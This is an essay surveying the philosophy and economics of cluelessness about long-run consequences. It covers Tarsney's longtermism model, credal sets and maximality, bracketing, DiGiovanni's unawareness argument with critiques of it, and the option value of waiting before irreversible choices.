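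MacAskill and Mogensen take a difficult case for this reply from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance could lower everyone's overall risk of death, but many people feel that it would be wrong for the town to use it. Someone who holds the view Unruh explores has to accept the ambulance or find another objection to it. Accepting it seems less bad than concluding that nobody should leave the house.

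MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. An agent who aims to improve the long-run future, for example by making human extinction less likely, has an expected long-run benefit to set against the long-run harms. They concede that this is extremely demanding, because it permits little else. It is also unclear why their argument would not apply to such an agent. Anyone who helps civilisation last another million years plays a part in every murder and road death of that period, and if those harms count double, they weigh heavily against saving civilisation.

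In a 2020 lecture, Greaves similarly suggested responding to complex cluelessness by aiming at the far future from the start. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. Research on cooling the planet with reflective particles could weaken the will to cut emissions and leave the world warmer. Reducing nuclear stockpiles could make a first strike more tempting, because the other side would have less left to retaliate with. Studying dangerous pathogens to prevent pandemics could cause one through a laboratory leak. In each case, the agent has systematic reasons for and against acting and no settled way to weigh them, and so still faces complex cluelessness.

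### How long would a difference last?

Even if an agent knows which direction is better, its influence could wear off. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) examines whether this would undermine longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health spending in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), or years of life in good health. Spending on something like pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists a thousand years from now, when the model's "far future" begins. The agent's choice no longer matters after the first "nullifying event". For example, another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have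 taken its place anyway.

If these events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). When humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the research is:

value = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Here p is the increase in the chance that civilisation exists when the far future begins, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is the date when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Each year's value is discounted by the chance that something has already nullified the agent's influence. This resembles Moore's ripples, except that over time the effect becomes less likely to have survived, rather than smaller.

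Tarsney deliberately chose figures that make things hard for longtermism:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival from $1 million (p) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Value of civilisation on Earth (v) | 6 billion QALYs a year |
| End of life on Earth (T) | 500 million years |
| Value of each settled star | 300 million QALYs a year |
| Speed of settlement | one tenth of the speed of light |

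The figure for p is based on the assumption that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

Multiplying p by v gives 0.00012 QALYs a year. At that rate, the research takes about 83 million years to match the 10,000 QALYs from the health programmes. It is therefore the better choice only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 83 million years. An Earth-bound civilisation is unlikely to be that stable.

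The other version of the model assumes that humanity settles other stars. The settled region is a growing sphere, so the number of stars in it increases with the cube of time. Over part of the range, making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the research ten thousand times as valuable. The next table gives the value of the research as a multiple of that of the health programmes.

| Nullifying events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
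|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 per million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With settlement, the research wins if nullifying events are rarer than about one in 7,400 years. Tarsney considers this plausible but far from obvious.

The result changes again when the agent accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to settlement of the stars and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance to nullifying events occurring at most once per million years. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of this value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario in which the money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making the difference. Tarsney calls reliance on such tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs "Pascalian"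 and is uneasy about it. He concludes that longtermism holds for an agent that always maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it holds only because of these tiny probabilities.

With more generous assumptions, the case for the research relies less on long shots. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the future Earth supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, the research would be the better choice even if a nullifying event occurred about every 170 years. The break-even point was 83 million years before these two changes, and nobody can check either of them.

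The model also assumes that the research does more good than harm. If p is negative, as it would be if the research led to a laboratory leak, a stable future multiplies the harm by the same factor as it would have multiplied the benefit. Friederich's examples are therefore a more serious problem for the agent than the fading of its influence, because fading only reduces the value of acting, while mistaking a harmful effect for a good one turns that value into a loss.

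Tarsney suspects that preventing extinction has longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform or might have introduced it anyway. A reform that became locked in would be an exception.

### Traces of the distant past

Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead, except perhaps the founders of some family fortunes. But people can have lasting effects without predicting them, and economists have looked for such effects in historical records.

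Nathan Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, estimated how many people slave traders took from each part of Africa between 1400 and 1900. The countries that lost the most people for their size are poorer today. Nunn also found that traders took more people from areas that were initially more densely populated, so they don't seem to have simply gone to the poorest places.

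Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain imposed from 1573 to 1812. Communities inside a boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and their children were more likely to have stunted growth.

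Morgan Kelly (2019) raised a statistical objection to this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred districts provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. Two maps with large patches of high and low values will often match by accident. Kelly tested more than two dozen published studies by replacing the historical variable with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, this noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

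Kelly's test means that persistence is probably less common, or at least less well established, than the published results suggest. It doesn't rule out lasting effects or refute every study. Dell, for example, compared close neighbours, which removes many of the broad regional differences that produce false matches. Researchers also tend to study events they already suspect of having had lasting effects, so an agent can't use their findings to judge how long a typical choice matters.

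Even a sound result is little help in judging the much longer periods in Tarsney's model. If nullifying events happen once every 7,400 years on average, an effect has a 97% chance of lasting 190 years. If they happen ten times as often, it still has a 77% chance. Finding that one effect of forced labour lasted that long therefore barely favours the lower rate over the higher one. Yet with Tarsney's cautious figures, the research would be worth about as much as the health programmes at the lower rate and far less at the higher one. The officials who set up the forced-labour system in 1573 wanted silver. They changed life in those districts for centuries without intending the long-run effects or, apparently, foreseeing them.

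## Should the agent act on a best guess or withhold judgement?

A donor who can't tell whether funding bed nets or granting wishes will do more good over the next few centuries still has to decide where to send the money. The donor could settle on the most plausible probabilities, however rough, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Or the donor could accept that no single set of probabilities is justified and withhold judgement about which option is better overall.

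### Why use more than one probability?

Suppose someone asks the donor how likely it is that saving children's lives will eventually exhaust a country's resources. The donor might say 0.4, but could just as easily say 0.35 or 0.5. Kollin and colleagues argue that any exact answer would be arbitrary and would misdescribe what the donor believes. The evidence also fits many numbers. They draw on the philosopher James Joyce's proposal that a probability function belongs in the credal set if it is compatible with the evidence.

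Being unable to rank two options under a credal set is different from judging them equal. In the invented figures for the donor's choice, paying for wishes has an expected value of 6, and paying for nets has one between −60 and 15. Suppose the wish charity now offers an extra benefit worth 1, raising the expected value of wishes to 7. If the donor had judged the options equal, they would now prefer wishes. But 7 also lies between −60 and 15, so the donor still can't say which option is better.

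Ignorance doesn't always justify a wide range of credences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, repeats Joyce's example of drawing a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. You know nothing about your coin's bias, but your credence that it will land heads should be exactly ½. The donor's evidence has no such symmetry. Mogensen concedes, however, that nobody has a workable theory of how wide a credal set should be, and much of the dispute depends on that width.

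### What maximality permits

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for choosing. One such rule, maximality, permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The nets have a higher expected value on some functions in the donor's set and the wishes on others, so the donor may choose either.

Mogensen applies this reasoning to the real charities. In 2018 GiveWell estimated that the nets saved a young child's life for about $4,500, while granting a single wish cost about $7,500. These effects alone would clearly favor the nets, but the nets also affect population, and studies have produced conflicting results about how. Parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them, which may or may not offset the lives saved.

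A change in population in either direction could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites calculations by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which reducing that chance by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than a billion lives. A tiny disagreement about the chance of extinction can therefore outweigh everything GiveWell measured. Mogensen thinks the evidence is ambiguous enough that a reasonable credal set will include at least one probability function that favours the wishes. If so, maximality doesn't require the donor to choose the nets.

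He admits he can't prove the set must be that wide. He is inclined to believe the nets are better, but he knows of no decision theory that implies this and also properly accounts for both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty.

Other rules for credal sets also have problems. The maxmin rule, for example, picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Under this rule, the donor would fund the wishes, because their worst-case expected value is 6, compared with −60 for the alternative. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

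The liberal rule, as he calls it, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability function. With two options it agrees with maximality, but with more it can be stricter. If the nets are harmful because they increase population, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than paying for wishes. If some option beats the wishes on each probability function, but no single option beats them on all, the liberal rule forbids paying for wishes while maximality still permits it.

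The liberal rule seems more sensible here, but it conflicts with a common attitude to unknown odds. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the chance of black is below a third, and the second only if it is above a third. The liberal rule therefore forbids holding both preferences, while maximality allows it.

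### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), one of Kollin's co-authors, extends the problem from a pair of charities to every choice in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

1. **Normative.** To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, an agent must in some sense expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give that action a higher expected value.
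2. **Conceptual.** If the agent's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, it has no basis for expecting the idealised value of one action to be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other.
3. **Empirical.** Largely because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another.

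Reserving some probability for "everything I haven't thought of" doesn't resolve unawareness, because the agent has no principled way to choose that probability or to judge how good or bad those possibilities are. DiGiovanni argues that it is also implausible that unknown good and bad effects cancel out exactly in expectation, because finding one unexpected effect should change what we believe about those still to be found. For example, a donor who learns that foreign aid can weaken a government's health services has some reason to suspect other political side effects.

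Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide the agent, so the conclusion doesn't imply that nothing matters or that anything is permissible. Saving a child is a good reason to buy bed nets, but DiGiovanni claims that we can't tell how it compares with all the other reasons for and against buying them. The argument doesn't favour doing nothing, either, since inaction has consequences just as hard to assess.

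DiGiovanni's view also allows predictions about everyday matters. DiGiovanni thinks these differ only in degree from predictions about the total good, but that with the total good, the details we can't fill in are easily enough to decide which option is better.

Whether the argument is right can matter to what the agent should do, because the agent has values besides improving the distant future. Someone who plans to break a promise for the sake of the distant future, for example, loses the justification for breaking it if the argument succeeds. Some readers overlook this when they respond that they may as well ignore the argument, since if it is right, no action is better than any other and they lose nothing by acting as if it were wrong. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) develops a related idea, that an agent unsure which moral view is correct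 can set aside the views that don't settle what to do and act on those that do.

### The case for best guesses

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that rational agents must have exact credences. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers you a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. You know that a second bet will follow immediately, paying $15 if the claim is true and costing you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10, so maximality lets you refuse each of them and leave with nothing. This can't happen to someone with a single credence who maximises expected value, because at least one of the bets always has an expected value of at least $2.50.

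Mogensen notes that a defender of maximality can answer that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice on its own is not. In *Unsharp Sharpness* (2014), Sahlin and Weirich also resist Elga's conclusion. As Mogensen explains, an agent that follows the maxmin rule and thinks ahead will take both bets, because it knows that after accepting the first it will accept the second to secure the $5. The example shows that agents with credal sets have to plan ahead, but not that they need exact credences.

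Money-pump arguments are a similar objection. Suppose a donor has promised money to the net charity. A broker offers to switch the gift to the wish charity, and later offers to switch it back for a $10 fee. Maximality permits each switch on its own. If the fee is simply a loss, a donor who makes both switches ends up with the original gift and $10 less.

Kollin and colleagues answer with "wise choice", a rule from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Before starting, the agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan on every probability function. Switching and switching back is worse than never switching, so the agent won't do it. The drawback is that the agent must remember options it no longer has. When the broker makes the second offer, the only reason to refuse is that the donor could earlier have kept the nets for free. Critics hold that rational agents consider only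 the choices still ahead of them, but DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than the normative premise. Remembering seems a small burden for one person, but it could be harder for a government, since new officials would have to know what their predecessors gave up.

An objection that goes back to the philosopher Caspar Hare concerns trust in one's better-informed self. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two envelopes contains a pledge to the nets and which a pledge to the wishes. Someone then adds a benefit worth 1 to the left envelope. On every probability function, the left envelope is worth 1 more than the right, so the donor should prefer it. But if the donor opened the envelopes, this preference would disappear:

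| Left envelope contains | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Nets, with the extra benefit | −59 to 16 | 6 |
| Wishes, with the extra benefit | 7 | −60 to 15 |

The donor therefore prefers the left envelope while knowing that looking inside will remove that preference, whatever is there. DiGiovanni replies that we can't use a principle about deferring to one's future self to work out which pledge has better expected consequences, or why. This is true, but the donor's position is still strange, and that is a real drawback of using credal sets.

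Others point out that we have to choose anyway. Nate Soares compares this to being forced at gunpoint to guess a precise minute. You would give your best answer, however uncomfortable that felt. DiGiovanni agrees that we must choose, but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to choose one option over another. That seems right, since people forced to choose between two identical tins of soup don't prefer one just because they had to choose.

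Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable credal sets are wide enough to cause trouble. According to Kollin and colleagues, Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable set contains a probability function on which efforts to reduce risks from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because such efforts can backfire in ways nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that unawareness is no more fundamental a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that with ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the possibilities we are weighing.

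The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world. If we had to give up every belief we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic, we would have hardly any left. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive the total value of an action's consequences, so a judgement about the total is only as good as the judgements about the consequences.

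This reply works well for the choice between nets and wishes, because nobody has seen the total consequences of a donation the way we see tables and chairs every day. The reply is less convincing for extreme cases. DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of actions, so it implies that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring to avoid a nuclear war rather than start one. Many people will be more confident that this implication is false than that all three premises are true.

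Gregory Lewis claims more modestly that our guesses about which actions are better are at least slightly more accurate than chance. People have beaten chance when forecasting hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks similar reasoning should work to some extent here. If it does, following a best guess will on average do better than choosing at random. DiGiovanni objects that nobody has direct evidence of this for an action's total consequences, and that our guesses may reflect which possibilities happen to occur to us. Biased guesses could even do worse than chance. The forecasting record supports Lewis's claim over years and sometimes decades, but it is little evidence about centuries.

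Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026) suggests that when an agent meets an argument it hadn't considered, it may already have had all the relevant facts and simply not worked out what they implied. On this view, its best guesses are provisional results of an unfinished calculation. A chess player, for instance, can't calculate every line to the end of the game but can still judge that one position is better than another. The comparison is helpful but limited, because chess players can improve their judgement by finding out whether they won, while an agent may not learn how its long-run choices turn out.

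### Heuristics and bracketing

Several proposals take a middle course between assigning exact probabilities and suspending judgement, guiding the agent without claiming to know the total effect of each option. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (2020) suggested using heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. For example, a donor might choose the health charity that saves the most lives per dollar over the next few years and leave later effects out of the calculation.

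DiGiovanni objects that if we aim to do the most good overall, we need some reason to think that the heuristic helps us do that. We usually trust a rule of thumb because it has worked, and nobody knows whether this one has worked over the long run. It is still a sensible rule for a donor who aims to save lives now.

Kollin and colleagues propose a more systematic method called bracketing, in which the agent sets aside the consequences they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. The donor's case has three beneficiaries: the child who needs a net, the child who wants a wish, and the future. The nets give the first child 10 and the wishes give the second child 1, so if the donor sets the future aside, the nets are the better choice.

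The published figures need a small change for this to work. They put the chance of depletion at 0.3 with the wishes and at least 0.3 with the nets, so the nets are never better for the future and may be worse. The donor is therefore not clueless about the future taken on its own. If we lower the bottom of the nets' range to 0.2, the future is worth 5 with the wishes and anything from −70 to 20 with the nets. It is then unclear which option is better for the future, and bracketing favours the nets as intended.

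The method has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately and leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Top-down bracketing uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for which the combined comparison is clear. Both versions favor the nets here, but they can give different answers in other cases.

Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and also gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, depending on a fact we are completely clueless about. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cal would get nothing under A. Ben and Cal might each do better under either option, so under bottom-up bracketing we leave them both out and choose A because it is better for Ann. But the total is certain to be 20 under B and 11 under A. Under top-down bracketing we consider all three people together and choose B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer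 top-down bracketing.

Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In this example, adapted from one of theirs, we are again clueless about whether the fact X is true:

| Option | Ann | Ben if X is true | Ben if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben, so the agent prefers A because it is better for Ann. For the same reason, the agent prefers B to C. But whether or not X is true, C is better for Ben than A by more than it is worse for Ann, so the agent prefers C to A.

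An agent with these rankings can give up value for nothing. Suppose it has A and knows that it will receive three offers in turn: a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. If it still had A when offered C, it would switch to C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B when offered it. But it prefers even the worse version of A to B, so it accepts the first offer, although it could have kept A by refusing all three offers.

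To avoid this, Kollin and colleagues first apply wise choice to remove any plan that is worse than another feasible plan on every probability function, and then use bracketing only on the plans that remain. The agent then turns down the worse version of A and takes B. They aren't sure this is the best solution, and they suspect it could go wrong when the agent can gather information.

A more practical difficulty is how to divide up the future. In the donor's example, the whole future counts as one beneficiary. But bed nets may be clearly better for some future people and clearly worse for others. A bottom-up comparison includes all of these people, and we may have no idea how their gains and losses add up. The donor's choice also affects who will exist, so Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead of people. Either way, whether bracketing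 gives an answer depends on how we divide up the future, and nobody has shown that one way of doing so is correct.

### The Cluelessness Critiques Competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered up to $50,000, in addition to the ordinary prizes, for an original solution or a critique "decisive enough to move the debate".

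The forum received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, report that Elliott Thornley won the $2,500 first prize, and that Magnus Vinding and an author writing as "Impartial Partially" each won $1,500. The judges did not award the $50,000 prize, which remains open. They saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

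The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another co-author of the bracketing paper. All three had already published work arguing that the problem is serious, so the fact that they remained unconvinced is only weak evidence that the essays failed. Vinding entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with each of them before and thought blind judging would be fairer.

*Bottom-up bracketing*, an essay by Impartial Partially, defends the bottom-up version of bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues rejected. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, only Ann has a clear complaint against either option, so the agent should choose the one that is better for her. The essay moved DiGiovanni somewhat towards the bottom-up version, although he doubts that any well-motivated form of bracketing will tell us what to do in practice.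 He notes that donating bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

However, it is hard to see why a benevolent agent should side with Ann. If the agent chooses A for her sake, one of the two men gets 10 when the other could have had 20, and not knowing which man will benefit is no reason to care less about him.

### Preferring something to a degree

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) argues that maximality is too abrupt. Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from just below zero to a million. Under maximality, neither option ranks above the other. But if a tiny piece of new evidence raises the bottom of the range to just above zero, the action becomes strictly better. It seems implausible that so little evidence should matter so much when all the earlier evidence in favour counted for nothing.

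Everyday choices raise the same problem. Some far-fetched possibility might always prevent complete agreement across the credal set, even about whether ordinary safety precautions help prevent injury. Maximality would then permit either taking or skipping them. If it favours precautions over a short period but not over a long one, a clear preference must suddenly vanish at some point in between.

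Vinding suggests that preferences should come in degrees. He offers a simple formula as an illustration. If neither option is better on every probability function, the degree to which the agent favours A over B is:

degree = (midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) ÷ (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range)

Suppose an action has a direct benefit of 10 and its later effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Its total value ranges from −990 to 1,010, so the agent favours it over doing nothing to a degree of 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01. Uncertainty about the later effects weakens the case for acting but doesn't remove it.

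With the repaired figures for the donor's choice, the value of the nets ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15, and the wishes are worth exactly 6. The degree of preference for the nets is (−15 − 6) ÷ 45, or about −0.47, so the formula moderately favours the wishes, while bracketing favours the nets. The figures are invented and aren't evidence about the real charities, but the example shows that two reasonable ways of avoiding indecision can lead to opposite choices.

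Clifton objects that adding the same background event to both options can reverse the formula's verdict. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

| | Expected values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background event | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with the event | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the event | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

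The formula ranks A above B at first, but ranks B above A once we include something that the choice doesn't affect. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable if we care about the range of total outcomes, and that the formula is only one example of a graded approach. He also thinks maximality has worse implications. Still, an agent using this formula might have to change its mind about a donation because of events in another galaxy, which is hard to accept.

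Clifton's main concern, which DiGiovanni shares, is that we may not know enough about the ends of the ranges to tell which option the formula favours, which would leave us clueless again. Vinding expects such cluelessness to be much less common than under maximality. But his formula depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates, which are usually the ones the agent has least reason to trust.

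### Choosing by the toss of a coin

Thornley's winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), accepts credal sets but argues that they rule out more than DiGiovanni thinks. Suppose you are almost completely clueless about some claim, so your credence in it runs from 0.5% to 99.5%. You can choose an action that saves 100 people if the claim is true, another that saves 100 people if it is false, or a third that saves one person for certain. The table gives the expected number of lives saved.

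| Option | Credence 0.5% | Credence 50% | Credence 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the agent can't toss a coin, maximality permits saving just one person, because each gamble is worse than that at one end of the range of credences. But saving one person is never the best option, and choosing it seems wrong. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 people in expectation, whatever the right credence is. That is better than saving one person on every probability function, so maximality forbids saving only one when the coin toss is available.

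More generally, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an option isn't the best on any probability function, some random mixture of other options beats it on all of them. So an impartial altruist can justifiably prefer some actions to others, even if it is hard to work out which mixture is better. But if an option alone is best on one of the functions, nothing can beat it on all of them. Thornley concludes that a clueless agent should choose such an option. One way to find one is to maximise expected value using the probabilities the agent would give if forced to name them. This is almost the same as acting on a best guess, except that the agent doesn't have to believe the chosen option is better than the rest.

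Thornley also proposed a practical test for ruling options out. He claimed that giving exactly $5 to the wish charity can't be the best option, because no amount of reflection would show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as its neighbours, in which case no option is better. Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. We would instead have to ask directly whether reflection could ever lead you to rank an option first, or joint first, among everything you could do, and he concedes that this is much harder to answer.

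Clifton also objects that being the best option on one probability function is very weak support, because the same option may be terrible on another. In his example, staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function but disastrous on another, where the best option is leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. He would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

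Clifton also dislikes having to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, you face one of the two gambles, and you don't prefer either of them to saving one person for certain. So you would be choosing a plan knowing that you won't prefer to complete it, much like the donor who prefers the unopened envelope. Clifton calls this an unfortunate feature of comparing options across a whole credal set, and admits that he has no better rule. Thornley answers that his own advice never requires anyone to toss a coin, because he uses the mixtures only to show which options are bad.

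If the donor can choose only between nets and wishes, Thornley's rule permits both, because each is best under some probability functions. With more charities available, the rule might exclude wishes, as Mogensen's example of family planning suggests. But it would still permit both nets and family planning if each is best under a different function.

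## What changes when a choice cannot be undone?

An agent that can't tell which of two options is better may not have to choose yet. Waiting is especially attractive when acting is irreversible, because an agent that waits can usually still act later. Economists have worked out how much this flexibility is worth and when acting at once is better.

### The value of waiting

Part of the theory grew out of a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. According to *Mining with Environmental Risk* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015), a standard cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam even after allowing for uncertainty. But the analysis ignored that a dam would end any chance of enjoying the wild river later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to take this into account.

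Suppose a planner can build a dam now and gain 10 in the first year. After that, the dam is worth another 100 if the valley's ecosystem copes and −100 if it collapses. The planner thinks the ecosystem will cope with probability 0.6. Building now has an expected value of 10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100), or 30. Never building is worth 0, so a planner who considers only these two options would build.

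If the planner waits a year, the first 10 is lost. But suppose a study that year reveals whether the ecosystem would cope. The planner then builds only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100, or 60.

Only part of the value of waiting comes from learning. A planner who waited and learned nothing would still build a year later, with an expected value of 60 − 40, or 20. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping an option open because the planner can use information that arrives later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without it, which here is 60 − 20, or 40.

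As Traeger shows, the planner should compare the value of building now with the whole value of waiting. That is 60, made up of the quasi-option value of 40 and the 20 that doesn't depend on learning. Comparing building now with the 40 alone would be a mistake. If the dam brought in 30 in its first year instead of 10, building now would be worth 50, which is more than 40 but less than 60, so the planner should still wait. Investors use a related "option value", which measures how much an agent gains from being able to wait instead of having to choose now or never. For the original dam, building now is worth 30, so the option value is 60 − 30, or 30.

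Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why learning never lowers the value of waiting. A planner who waits for a study to show which of two cases holds can pick the better option in each, while a planner who decides without it must pick one option for both, which can't be better on average. This is true even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have missed this value by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

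Waiting can help even a planner who is clueless about the dam. Suppose the planner can say only that the probability of the good case is between 0.3 and 0.8. The expected value of building now is then anywhere from −30 to 70, and never building is worth 0, so maximality permits either. Waiting for the study has an expected value of 30 if the probability is 0.3 and 80 if it is 0.8, and it beats both alternatives at every probability in the range. Maximality therefore requires the planner to wait. Waiting helps here because the study settles the question within a year, which no study could do for the long-run effects of bed nets.

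### When building now is better

The study might not arrive in time, or officials might ignore it. Suppose the planner has probability q of learning the truth and using it, and otherwise builds a year later anyway. Waiting is then worth 60q + 20(1 − q), which exceeds 30 only if q is above 0.25.

The opportunity can also disappear during the wait, perhaps because a lender withdraws. Even if the study is certain to arrive, building now is better once the risk of losing the opportunity exceeds one half. The table combines both problems, with building now worth 30 throughout.

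| Chance of learning and using the truth | Waiting, no risk of losing the opportunity | Waiting, 25% risk | Waiting, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 25% | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |
| 0% | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Modest doubts about whether the planner will learn and whether the opportunity will last are enough to remove the advantage of waiting. If the planner has a 50% chance of learning and a 25% risk of losing the opportunity, waiting and acting now are equally good.

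The advantage of waiting also depends on how permanent the dam is. Suppose the planner could demolish the dam after bad news, at a cost of c, and so avoid the loss of 100. Building now would then be worth 70 − 0.4c, which is better than waiting if demolition costs less than 25. Many real choices can be only partly undone. People can replant a cleared forest, for instance, but the new one will have a different ecology.

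Costello and Kolstad think quasi-option value will change the decision about a project like a dam only in a narrow range of cases, where the benefits slightly outweigh the expected costs. In the example, the range is fairly wide. If the probability of the good case is between 0.45 and 0.9, building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still. The range narrows as delay becomes more expensive. If the dam brought in 50 in its first year, the range would be only 0.25 to 0.5.

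Costello and Kolstad also describe a king who can mine gold worth 50 billion, but with a 1% chance that the mine will cause 51 billion in environmental damage. Mining now has an expected value of 49.49 billion. Under a standard economic theory, the value of gold in the ground rises at the rate of interest, so the king loses nothing by leaving it there. If he waits until he knows whether the mine would cause the damage, and mines only if it is safe, the expected value is 49.5 billion. Waiting is therefore slightly better, even though the mine looks like an excellent investment.

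There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for cost-benefit analysts, describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but it mattered much less than how analysts valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, people valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup.

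### When better information favours less flexibility

The irreversibility effect is the tendency for expected information to favour options that keep later choices open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the dam. Once the planner has built, nothing is left to decide, so a better study can raise the value of waiting but not the value of building. He also proved it for a planner who paves over farmland in stages, who should pave less at first the more they expect to learn.

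But Epstein also found that the effect can reverse. In one case, a person divides their wealth between spending in three periods. Savings from the first period are safe, while savings from the second earn an unknown return. If the person will learn the return before the second period's decision, they have a reason to save more at first, because money already spent can't be saved once they have the information. But knowing the return will also help them plan, so they need less of a cushion and have more reason to spend now.

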